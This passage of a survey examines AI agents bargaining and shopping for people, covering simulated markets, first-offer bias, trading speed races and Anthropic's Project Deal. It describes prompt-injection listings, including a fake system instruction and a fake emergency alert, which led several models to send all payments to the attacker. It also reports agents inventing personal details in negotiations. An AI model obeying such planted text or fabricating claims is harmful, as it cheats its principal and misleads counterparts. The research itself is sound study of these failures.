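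| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |

Overall, the agents created 95.4% of the possible surplus. Of every $100 available, they lost $2.89 by choosing the wrong quantity, $1.11 by failing to agree and $0.56 through deals that lost money for one side. The last figure is small because most of the money one side loses in such a deal goes to the other, but the loss can still be severe for the principal who bears it.

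GPT-4o-mini accepted loss-making deals in 36.2% of its negotiations, although it had exceeded its budget less often than any other buyer in Zhu's experiment. This is probably because the tasks differed. Checking a price against a budget means comparing two numbers, whereas this buyer had to work out its expected revenue to know its limit. In 79% of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A principal who tests an agent only with a simple price limit could therefore miss a serious weakness.

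Most of the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models that don't reason before answering. They are also the oldest, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from reasoning and how much from general progress.

The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice as many as the benchmark. Liang and Xu calculate that this delay reduced the surplus by 21% to 34%, depending on how patient the two sides were. However, even the most patient agents in their game lost 10% of a deal's value with every extra round. Real rounds between AI agents take seconds, so the loss would be negligible at an ordinary interest rate, and Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test.

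The prompts told both agents how quickly each side's profit would shrink. These rates affected the split more than anything else in the experiment, as Rubinstein's theory would predict, but the agents divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in the theoretical benchmark. When the seller was the impatient one, the buyer got 71%, compared with 91% in the benchmark. A language model may therefore take less from a slow human than Rubinstein's players, who would leave the human 28 cents. But these agents were facing copies of themselves, and a company could instruct its agent to press harder.

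A principal can also choose how patient to claim to be. Liang and Xu compared the earnings of sellers for whom delay was moderately costly when their prompts gave different levels of patience. Seven of the nine models earned the most when the prompt overstated the seller's patience. However, the counterpart's prompt also presented the false figure as fact, and a real counterpart might not believe it.

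Liang and Xu also matched the three flagship models against each other, which is close to giving both sides equally good representatives. Gemini-3-Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, even though it had created nearly all of the possible surplus when bargaining with itself. So a model that is good at finding profitable deals can still get its principal a small share of the surplus.

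Among one company's models, the stronger model did better as both seller and buyer. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 raised a seller's share by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. The same upgrade raised a buyer's share by 3 to 10 points. The seller's model again mattered somewhat more than the buyer's, but the difference was much smaller than in Zhu's experiment.

### Failures that persist in newer models

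Strong models now rarely break a clear financial limit when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), negotiations with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the seller had no violations in any of five price bands. No model's violations rose or fell systematically with the price of the item, so a principal can't assume that an unreliable agent will be more careful with expensive items.

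There is less evidence that agents have learned when to give up. Liang and Xu's flagship models always reached a deal, but in all of their negotiations a deal could benefit both sides. Zhu's agents got stuck mainly when the buyer's budget was too low for any acceptable deal. Liang and Xu also gave their buyers no budget, so their results don't show whether newer agents still bargain less when their principals have more money.

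The seller's opening price still affects what the buyer pays. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that sellers got higher prices by starting high. When the reasoning model o1 replaced GPT-4o as the buyer, the price was lower in 35 of 50 cases. For one apartment, the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer $1,530, and o1 settled at $1,950. Buyers' agents were also more satisfied after a high opening price in 32 of 50 cases, apparently because they had talked the seller down from it, which is more worrying for a principal who relies on the agent's own report. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found that higher opening prices generally led to higher final prices, and that buyers paid less when they made the first offer.

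Some newer agents still represent their users poorly when judged on more than the deal itself. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether a personal agent gets a deal while respecting its user's privacy and consent, sometimes against an institution that stonewalls. The 17 models tested represented their users faithfully in 6% to 75% of cases, while a simple program with fixed rules did so in 92%. Models that closed more deals were usually more faithful, but 48% of all agreements still failed the test. In 29% of those failures the user gained financially, so checking for a signed deal or a profit would not have revealed the problem.

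## Magentic Marketplace: when the first offer wins

In most of the tests so far, a buyer's agent dealt with a single seller, so it couldn't miss another seller's better offer by accepting too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market where it could. The researchers, nearly all at Microsoft, had AI agents shop for customers among hundreds of businesses that also used AI agents. The customers' agents usually bought from whichever business made the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business a large advantage. That advantage came from how the customers' agents chose, and making those agents faster wouldn't have helped the customers.

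### How the simulated market works

A customer's agent starts with a request in ordinary language, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory of businesses, messages the ones that look promising and checks for replies. Each business has an agent with information about its menu, prices and amenities. The business's agent answers questions and sends order proposals listing items and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it, without asking the customer.

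The customer's agent starts without information on which businesses can fill the order or what they charge, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget. Much of the work is therefore finding the right seller rather than haggling.

The researchers invented all the customers and businesses. One version of the market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities.

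A formula scored each purchase:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items.

Suppose a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, so the value is $22. If the agent pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, the customer gains $12. If it pays $8 at a restaurant without live music, the customer loses $8, because a partial match is worth nothing. Many real diners would mind the missing music much less, so the formula probably exaggerates the harm from a partial match.

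Adding up all the customers' utilities gives consumer welfare, the main measure in the experiments. Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with four simple rules:

| Rule | Information it uses |
|---|---|
| Pick at random among businesses that sell the items | Menus |
| Pick the cheapest business that sells the items | Menus and prices |
| Pick at random among businesses with the items and amenities | Menus and amenities |
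| Pick the cheapest business with the items and amenities | Everything |

The last rule gives the highest possible welfare. The rules had their information from the start, whereas the AI agents had to ask for it.

### More search results, worse purchases

In the easiest version, which the researchers call perfect search, each customer's agent received the three best matches and only had to question them and choose. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the same experiments, also lists GPT-4.1 as nearly optimal, but alongside Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 instead of Gemini-2.5-Flash.

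In the more realistic version, the agent wrote its own search query and received lists of ten businesses, matched by the words in their menus. Welfare was lower, but the commercial models still did better than the first two rules, which means they beat a shopper who knew every price and never asked about amenities. Some open models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. Qwen3-14B sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought one thing after another for no clear reason.

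The researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 to test whether AI representatives do better when they can consider far more sellers than a person would. Welfare fell for every model tested. It fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more.

The blog post gives rough dollar totals for the welfare of the 100 customers. With Sonnet 4, welfare fell from $1,800 to $600, or from about $18 to $6 per customer, when the best possible result was about $22 per customer. With GPT-4.1, it fell from $1,850 to $1,700, the highest total with the long list. GPT-4o had the smallest percentage loss, but it started from only $1,550.

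Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the exception, sent more than 100 messages per customer when it had 100 results, but the welfare it achieved still fell from $1,700 to $1,350. Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

The market's design probably explains part of the decline. The researchers generated the businesses around the customers' orders, three per customer, and made sure that no order was contained in another. Most businesses in a list of 100 would therefore have been wrong for any given customer. The experiment tests whether an agent can ignore many unsuitable sellers more than it tests how well the agent would choose among 100 good ones.

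Bansal and colleagues suggest another cause. An agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses has more text to keep track of and is more likely to get a bad offer early, which matters if it tends to accept early offers.

### The first offer usually wins

The researchers compared how often the customer's agent chose the first, second and third proposals it received. The blog post gives these rates:

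| Customer's model | Chose first offer | Chose second offer | Chose third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

First-proposal bias is an agent's tendency to accept the first acceptable offer without comparing later ones. Across all the tests, agents that made purchases chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first. That range fits most models, but the smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

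The samples may be small. All of these rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, as they would be if each model had made only 15 purchases in each test. In that case, GPT-4.1 took the first contractor's offer nine times, and an agent choosing at random among three offers would do so at least that often about 3% of the time. For gpt-oss-20b, which would have taken the first offer 12 times, the corresponding figure is about 0.03%. The bias is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

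It is also unclear how much the bias harmed the customers. In a related test, the researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders. If the three offers in the proposal test were identical too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first one, and the habit would be harmful only when a better offer was still to come. Welfare fell as search results got longer, which is consistent with such harm, but the researchers didn't separate the effect of accepting early from the effect of contacting the wrong businesses.

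The same models, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, chose each of the three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the search results. They could compare options on a list but failed to compare offers that arrived one after another.

One reason may be that such an agent takes one action at a time, looks at the result and then decides what to do next. After it writes to three restaurants and checks its messages, it may find only one proposal. It can pay, which finishes the task, or check again, which makes sense only if it expects a better offer from another restaurant. Bansal and colleagues suspect a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions spread out over time, because the pattern appeared in both commercial and open models.

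Training may be able to remove this bias. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* includes transcripts of an agent selling to several buyers who all open with bids between $9.00 and $10.50, whatever they can afford. The untrained agent settled on one of these early bids. After training by trial and error, the agent treated the opening bids as uninformative and pressed each buyer for more. Buyers with low and medium budgets barely raised their bids, so the agent could tell they were near their limits. A few transcripts can't show how reliably the training works, but they suggest that the bias isn't a fixed property of language models.

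The customer's agent here accepts the first proposal it reads, so running it ten times faster would only make it pay sooner. An agent that waited a minute and compared the replies would probably do more for the customer. This problem differs from the one in bargaining theory, where a slow party loses because each refusal delays it.

A restaurant owner who answers messages between serving tables would lose nearly every order to a restaurant with an AI agent, even if the owner's food were cheaper. This gives the owner a strong reason to want a fast AI agent too. But once every restaurant has one, orders go to whichever agent replies a fraction of a second faster, and the restaurants compete on response times instead of food or prices.

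### Do newer models still do this?

Companies have since replaced all the commercial models in the experiment with newer ones. No one appears to have published a repeat of the proposal test with 2026 models, although several studies look at the order in which an agent sees its options.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested 28 models on choices between real New York hotels, with invented variations in price, room type and reviews. Each model saw every choice twice, the second time with the options swapped. Five small models, including Mistral 7B and two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, picked the first hotel on the list at least 88% of the time, whatever it cost. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the differences between hotels, though some still favoured one position.

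Kireyev treats the Magentic result as part of the same problem, but his experiment showed the model all the hotels at once. An agent that passes this test could still buy too early when offers arrive separately, as GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did in Microsoft's market.

List order can still influence newer agents. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave agents identical descriptions of software tools, and the first tool's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. Claude favoured the second tool instead. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a strong preference for the first option among AI shoppers. The direction and strength of the effect seem to depend on the model and the task, so a principal can't safely infer how one agent shops from tests of another.

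An agent that compares offers can still choose badly if it weighs them differently from its principal. Given the same hotel choices in Kireyev's experiment, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models in the same family also differed. At a typical price of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more for one extra point in a hotel's review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, would pay $500 more. A customer who switched to a cheaper version of the same assistant might end up in more expensive hotels without changing their instructions.

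### False claims and hidden instructions in listings

A business can also try to influence the agent before any conversation starts. In Microsoft's market, every business had a short description that customers' agents saw in the search results. The researchers compared an honest description with five manipulative ones:

| Condition | What the description contained |
|---|---|
| Control | An honest description |
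| Authority | Invented awards and certificates |
| Social proof | Invented reviews and customer numbers |
| Loss aversion | Warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants |
| Basic prompt injection | A fake system instruction to always choose this business |
| Strong prompt injection | A fake emergency alert accusing named rivals of disease outbreaks and fraud |

The Inject+Voss agent in the MIT competition had to trick each opponent in conversation. A false listing takes even less effort, because a business writes it once and every agent that finds it in a search reads it.

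Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted everything except the strong injection, which had some effect. The sources conflict on GPT-4.1. The paper lists it among the resistant models, but a chart caption in the blog post describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the business that used it. The last two also bought more from businesses with fake awards and reviews. A company might choose either of these small models to save money, which would make its customers easy to cheat.

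More recent work suggests that subtle persuasion may keep working after crude attacks stop working. *Advertising to Agents* tested sales praise such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", and all five models in its first study preferred the praised tool to one with a neutral description. The agents gave verifiable claims no more weight than unverifiable ones. Praise also led some agents to choose tools that couldn't do the job, even when the description stated the tool's numerical limit. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added invented cues to worse options in shopping, recruitment and academic tasks, and found that even highly capable models could be misled by them.

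A filter for suspicious instructions would miss these tactics because praise isn't an instruction. *A Cue's Hidden Price* proposes measuring their effect in money. If an agent is equally likely to choose a $100 kettle and an otherwise identical $108 kettle labelled as a bestseller, the label is worth $8 to the seller, and the agent's principal pays for it. The measure also depends on how heavily the agent weighs price, so a larger figure doesn't always mean that an agent is more gullible.

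Waiting for more offers does nothing to stop this kind of manipulation. It may increase the risk, because an agent that reads 100 listings gives 100 businesses a chance to mislead it.

### The race for speed in share trading

Bansal and colleagues worry that first-proposal bias would start an arms race for response speed. Share trading has already had one.

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and news then arrives that makes the share worth £10.02. Other firms rush to buy at the old price while the first firm rushes to cancel its offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever reaches it first wins, even if the lead is tiny. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

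*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argued that the rules of the exchange were at fault. Competition between traders had raised the speed a firm needed to profit from the opportunities, without making them smaller or rarer. If every firm doubled its speed, one would still arrive first and make the same profit.

Ordinary market data doesn't record the losers of these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 43 trading days in 2015, which include failed attempts to buy or cancel. For an average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, they counted 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. About ten years earlier, firms commonly measured the race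 in thousandths of a second.

Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated from London to estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. Firms that post offers know they will sometimes lose a race, so they charge everyone a little more to trade. Removing the races would cut the cost of trading by an estimated 17%.

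The history partly supports both sides of the argument about AI representatives. Nearly all the firms in these races were fast by human standards, yet a handful took most of the prizes. Even if access to fast agents were widespread, the companies that own the fastest ones could similarly have a large advantage. But electronic trading also made trading cheaper overall, so an arms race can waste billions and still leave most people better off than under the old system. Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households saving for retirement needn't worry about the cost of the races.

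Budish and colleagues proposed to end the race with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster would gain from its lead only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before the interval closed, which would happen for about one piece of news in 10,000. The rest of the time, both firms' orders would go into the same auction, and the better price would win.

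In Microsoft's market, the first business to make an offer won because the customer's agent chose it, so each customer could switch to an agent that waits for more offers without anyone else changing. Share traders can't escape the speed race on their own, because the exchange decides how to process orders.

Marketplaces could also build batching into their rules. In the simulated market of *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), four merchants submit their offers at the same time without seeing each other's, and the customer takes the best one. A merchant there gains nothing by answering first, so batching would also protect customers whose agents tend to accept the first offer.

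### Collecting offers for a fixed time

Suppose a customer wants a fence repaired. The average price is $200, and the repair is worth twice that to them, or $400, as in Microsoft's formula. Their agent asks five contractors for offers, and every offer includes everything the customer needs.

| Offer arrives after | Price | Best price so far | Customer's gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | $230 | $230 | $170 |
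| 6 seconds | $210 | $210 | $190 |
| 40 seconds | $215 | $210 | $190 |
| 50 seconds | $180 | $180 | $220 |
| 3 hours | $165 | $165 | $235 |

An agent with first-proposal bias pays $230, while one that collects offers for a minute pays $180. Waiting until the evening would save another $15, perhaps because the last contractor works alone and answers messages after finishing a job.

Under the one-minute rule, the contractor who replied in 2 seconds has no advantage over the one who took 50. If the wait were longer, contractors could compete without an AI agent. A customer's agent that waits before choosing therefore reduces contractors' need for fast agents.

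More offers help less and less. Suppose prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $160 and $240, and the fast contractors are no cheaper or dearer than the slow ones. The lowest of n offers then averages:

160 + 80 / (n + 1) dollars

A single offer averages $200. The best of two averages $187, a saving of $13, and the best of five averages $173. The tenth offer saves only about 73 cents more. For a small repair, an agent could reasonably stop after four or five good offers, but for a house it should keep looking.

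A buyer can also approach several sellers at once instead of offering more money. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) models a platform that sets a maximum price, contacts several sellers simultaneously and, after a fixed wait, keeps at most one deal. If each seller accepts with probability q, the chance that at least one of m sellers accepts is 1 − (1 − q)^m.

Suppose the contractors' lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly between $160 and $240, and the agent offers $184. Each contractor has a 30% chance of accepting, so with five contractors the chance of a deal is 83%. To have the same chance with only one contractor, the agent would have to offer about $227.

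The customer could use the prompt to tell the agent to wait and compare. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, prompts buyers to find alternatives before they commit and sellers to "compare competing offers before accepting". But the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment sometimes broke a spending limit that their prompt stated three times, so a written request to be patient might fail too. Using ordinary software to block payments until the interval ends would be safer. The software could then discard any offer that lacks a required item and show the model the rest together. It could also have the model choose twice, with the order reversed the second time, to guard against a preference for the first option on the list.

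Comparing offers well matters as much as waiting for them. In Microsoft's market, Gemini-2.5-Flash heard from many businesses but still made worse purchases as the list of options grew. Waiting an hour for more offers doesn't help a customer who wants live music if the agent then picks a restaurant without it.

Sellers may respond with offers that expire quickly. If the $230 contractor gives the customer ten seconds to decide, the patient agent lets the offer expire and loses nothing. If the $180 contractor does the same, the agent misses that offer and pays $210. But a contractor who knows that the agent never buys before the minute is up has no reason to set a ten-second limit, because doing so would only lose them the job.

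Waiting is riskier when the customer isn't the only buyer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) simulates an exchange where buyers and sellers post prices for at most 300 turns and can each trade once per round. A buyer who is still holding out for a better price when the last turn ends buys nothing. Waiting can also lose a buyer a used bicycle listed at a very low price, which will go to whoever answers first unless the seller decides to collect offers too. For one-off bargains like this, a fast agent helps the buyer it represents, at least until the other buyers have one.

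## Project Deal: real goods and a disadvantage people did not notice

In Microsoft's simulated market, a restaurant could win an order just by answering first. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market where AI agents traded its employees' own belongings for them, and answering quickly gave an agent no advantage. In some versions of the market, about half of the employees were represented by a weaker model. The weaker model closed fewer deals and got worse prices, but people rated its deals about as fair as the stronger model's.

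### Four versions of one market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered to have AI agents buy and sell goods for them. Each had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent. Before the trading, Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers became the agent's instructions.

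The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack, a workplace chat program, without going back to the people they represented for advice or approval. Anthropic says no one should use such agents this way outside an experiment.

Rowan, an employee, asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent advertised for a bicycle of any kind and said it could spend up to $100. Another employee, Celine, had a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs, and her agent suggested about $75. Rowan's agent mentioned the tires and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent proposed $65, and they agreed on that price. The simulated sellers in Zhu and colleagues' study often raised their price towards a budget that the buyer had revealed, but Celine's agent didn't.

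Anthropic ran the whole market four times in parallel:

| Market | Models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A | Opus 4.5 for everyone | Real: people exchanged the goods |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Study only |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Study only |
| D | Opus 4.5 for everyone | Study only |

Opus 4.5 was the company's most capable model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. Participants did not know which market was real or how the markets differed until they had completed a survey. In the real market, which had more than 500 listed items, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

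### Taking speed out of the comparison

The system went through the agents in random order and gave each a turn to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. An agent that finished writing early still had to wait for its next turn. Small models usually write faster than large ones, so Haiku might have reached each new listing first if the agents could have posted at any time.

If two agents wanted the same lamp, whichever happened to go first might buy it, but the turn order favoured neither model. Any consistent difference between the models therefore came from how they used their turns, such as which listings they pursued, what they asked for and when they gave way.

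Chance could also have given Opus to the people with the most desirable things to sell. To rule this out, Anthropic compared each person's results in market B with the same person's results in market C. Suppose Ana has a dozen attractive items and Ben has three worn ones:

| | Market B | Market C |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Opus, 9 deals | Haiku, 7 deals |
| Ben | Haiku, 2 deals | Opus, 4 deals |

Ana and Ben each made two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Market B alone would suggest a difference of seven, because it includes the five extra deals that came from Ana's better goods. Statisticians call this method of comparing each person with themselves "person fixed effects". It gives each person their own baseline, which accounts for everything about them that stays the same, including their belongings and instructions. Only people whose model changed between markets provide evidence about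 the models.

Anthropic analyzed prices the same way, with a baseline for each item instead of each person. It used all four markets, across which 161 items sold at least twice. One was Celine's bicycle, which went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

### What the stronger model was worth

The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good:

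| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling an item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying an item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Likelihood that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |

The median price was $12 and the average was $20.05, so a gap of about $2.50 is substantial. In the real market, each person took part in 5.4 deals on average, half as a seller and half as a buyer. At that rate, worse prices would cost someone with a Haiku agent about $14 in a market where everyone else had Opus.

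Sellers' and buyers' agents mattered about equally here, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' simulation, where both sides knew a list price. A used ping-pong ball or a handmade painting has no list price for either side to rely on.

Opening prices seem to explain some of the advantage. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. The asking prices differed by $20, which is two-thirds of the $30 gap between the sale prices.

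Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with, so the price gaps could also partly reflect Opus finding buyers who would pay more and sellers who would accept less. The person Opus represents benefits either way, but someone who has already chosen a counterpart might gain less from the stronger model than these figures suggest.

Anthropic found that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. However, these averages cover different items. When the same items are compared, the estimated effect of the buyer's model is only $2.45, so more than half of the difference could be due to what the agents were trading.

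The effects on price nearly cancel when both sides use the same model. For the same item, two Opus agents would settle on a price an estimated 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would.

The extra deals may be harder for everyone to get at once. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The three study markets averaged 199, slightly more than the real market's 186, even though two of the three included Haiku agents. These totals are no evidence that a market with better agents produces more trade. Opus agents may instead have made deals with buyers and sellers who would otherwise have traded with somebody's Haiku agent, in which case the advantage would disappear once everyone had Opus.

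### Did people fail to notice, or not mind?

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. It asked them to rate individual deals and to rank the four bundles from best to worst. Of the 69 participants, 61 answered the ranking questions and 52 finished the survey.

The fairness scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, with 4 meaning an even deal. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Both averages were therefore close to even, although Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* takes them as a sign that the agents struggled to get especially good deals. People were also about equally satisfied with the two models' deals. Opus scored 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance.

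Twenty-eight participants were represented by Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus bundle higher and 11 their Haiku bundle. If everyone had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but cautions that it didn't design the experiment to examine this closely.

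With only 28 people, the ranking is weak evidence that users did not notice the disadvantage. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer the Opus bundle to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Even if 70% of all users would prefer it, a sample of 28 would fall short of 20 nearly half the time. The result is compatible with a true share of users preferring Opus anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

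People also had reasons other than price to prefer a bundle. Celine might see that her bicycle had sold for $27 less in one market and still rank that market first, because her agent there had found a book she had wanted for years.

The fairness ratings are closer to what Anthropic wanted to measure, but averaging them could hide a loss. Suppose 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller. A Haiku user who sold a lamp too cheaply might give that deal a 5, then give a 3 to a deal in which they overpaid for a book. Their average would be 4, or perfectly fair, even though they lost money on both deals.

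The small stakes may also help explain why people did not notice the disadvantage. The estimated loss of $14 was spread over five or six deals, and Anthropic had given people the money. Few people would spend long wondering whether a $12 lamp should have cost $9.55. Someone who suspected that an agent had cost them $5,000 of salary would check much more carefully.

However, the survey made a bad deal easier to spot than it would normally be, because participants could compare four outcomes, while the user of a real agent sees only one. If Celine's broken bicycle had been sold only in the market where it went for $38, she could not have learned from the deal that another agent could have sold it for $65. This lack of comparison is a better reason to expect unnoticed losses than the answers of 28 people.

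Losses too small to notice can add up. Roggio, writing in the ecommerce trade press, gives the example of a merchant whose purchasing agent consistently pays suppliers slightly too much. Overpaying by $2.45 per purchase would cost the merchant $24,500 over 10,000 purchases. But a merchant that size could give half of its orders to a different agent and compare the prices, which a household buying one sofa can't do.

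A more direct test would be to tell participants that one of their two agents was weaker and ask which. This would require several times as many participants, and goods valuable enough for them to care.

### Tough instructions had little effect

Participants wanted different things from their agents. Mark said he would be trading with coworkers and wanted them to think he was nice. Brian told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

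Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the gap shrank to about $1 and could have been due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also have been due to chance. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether an item sold.

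The agents seem to have taken people's requests into account. Rowan's agent kept its cowboy persona throughout, even when advertising a stuffed toy dog. An employee named Mikaela said her agent could buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic now keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf.

Still, the experiment was better at detecting the effect of a model than the effect of an instruction. The same person could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another, but gave the same instructions in both. Anthropic therefore had to compare people who gave aggressive instructions with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways. The estimated effect of aggression on the likelihood of a sale was 5.2 percentage points, not far below the 6.6 points for Opus, and neither was statistically significant.

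These results seem to conflict with the MIT competition, where prompts made a large difference. But the entrants there wrote whole strategies, while Mark and Brian mentioned a tone of voice to a model that could already haggle. Anthropic cites work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents affects the results.

### What the interviews left out

When participants met to exchange their goods, one discovered that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had guessed his taste so exactly from a short interview, but the purchase was nearly worthless to him, even at a good price.

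The agent had enough information to guess fairly well what he liked, but none about what he already owned. Most buyers wouldn't think to mention what they own, because they would never forget it themselves. Asking him a question before closing the deal would have prevented the mistake, and so would requiring him to ratify it. Everyone in the real market had Opus, so having a better model didn't prevent it. A score based on price and number of deals would have counted the snowboard purchase as a success.

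Other agents filled gaps in their mandates by making things up. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and it and the other party's agent took a surprisingly long time to arrange it. One of them apologised for a late reply, saying "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic says such details were invented, and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online instead of acting as that person's agent.

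The dog got its day out, and the false statement did no harm. In a negotiation over furniture, the same statement could cost the seller money. A buyer's agent told that the seller is moving house may assume the sofa has to go by the weekend and lower its offer. The seller might also have to explain the false statement afterwards.

### A market among colleagues

The participants were all volunteers who worked for Anthropic, the company that makes the agents. As coworkers, they had a reason to ask for friendly bargaining and little reason to cheat. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Nobody planted instructions in a listing, so the experiment doesn't show whether Opus would have kept its advantage against someone like Pungas, who tricked opponents into revealing their limits.

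All the agents were also versions of Claude. Two models from the same developer may share habits, such as splitting the difference, that make it easy for them to agree. A shopper whose agent negotiated with another company's model might have more trouble reaching a deal or face harder bargaining.

Anthropic designed the experiment, supplied both models and published the results. It charges more for Opus than for Haiku, so it benefits commercially from a finding that Opus gets better deals. But a company looking only for publicity would be unlikely to stress that customers may not notice when its cheaper product serves them badly. Zhu and colleagues found similar results with other companies' models, which makes the basic result easier to believe.

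The experiment had no group of people who bargained for themselves, so Project Deal shows the disadvantage of having a worse agent than the other side, but not of having no agent. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, so they evidently found it worthwhile. But without agents, they might have got better prices by haggling in person or, more likely, not have bothered to sell items such as a bag of ping-pong balls.

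### A second trial with books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, describes a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports 201 participants.

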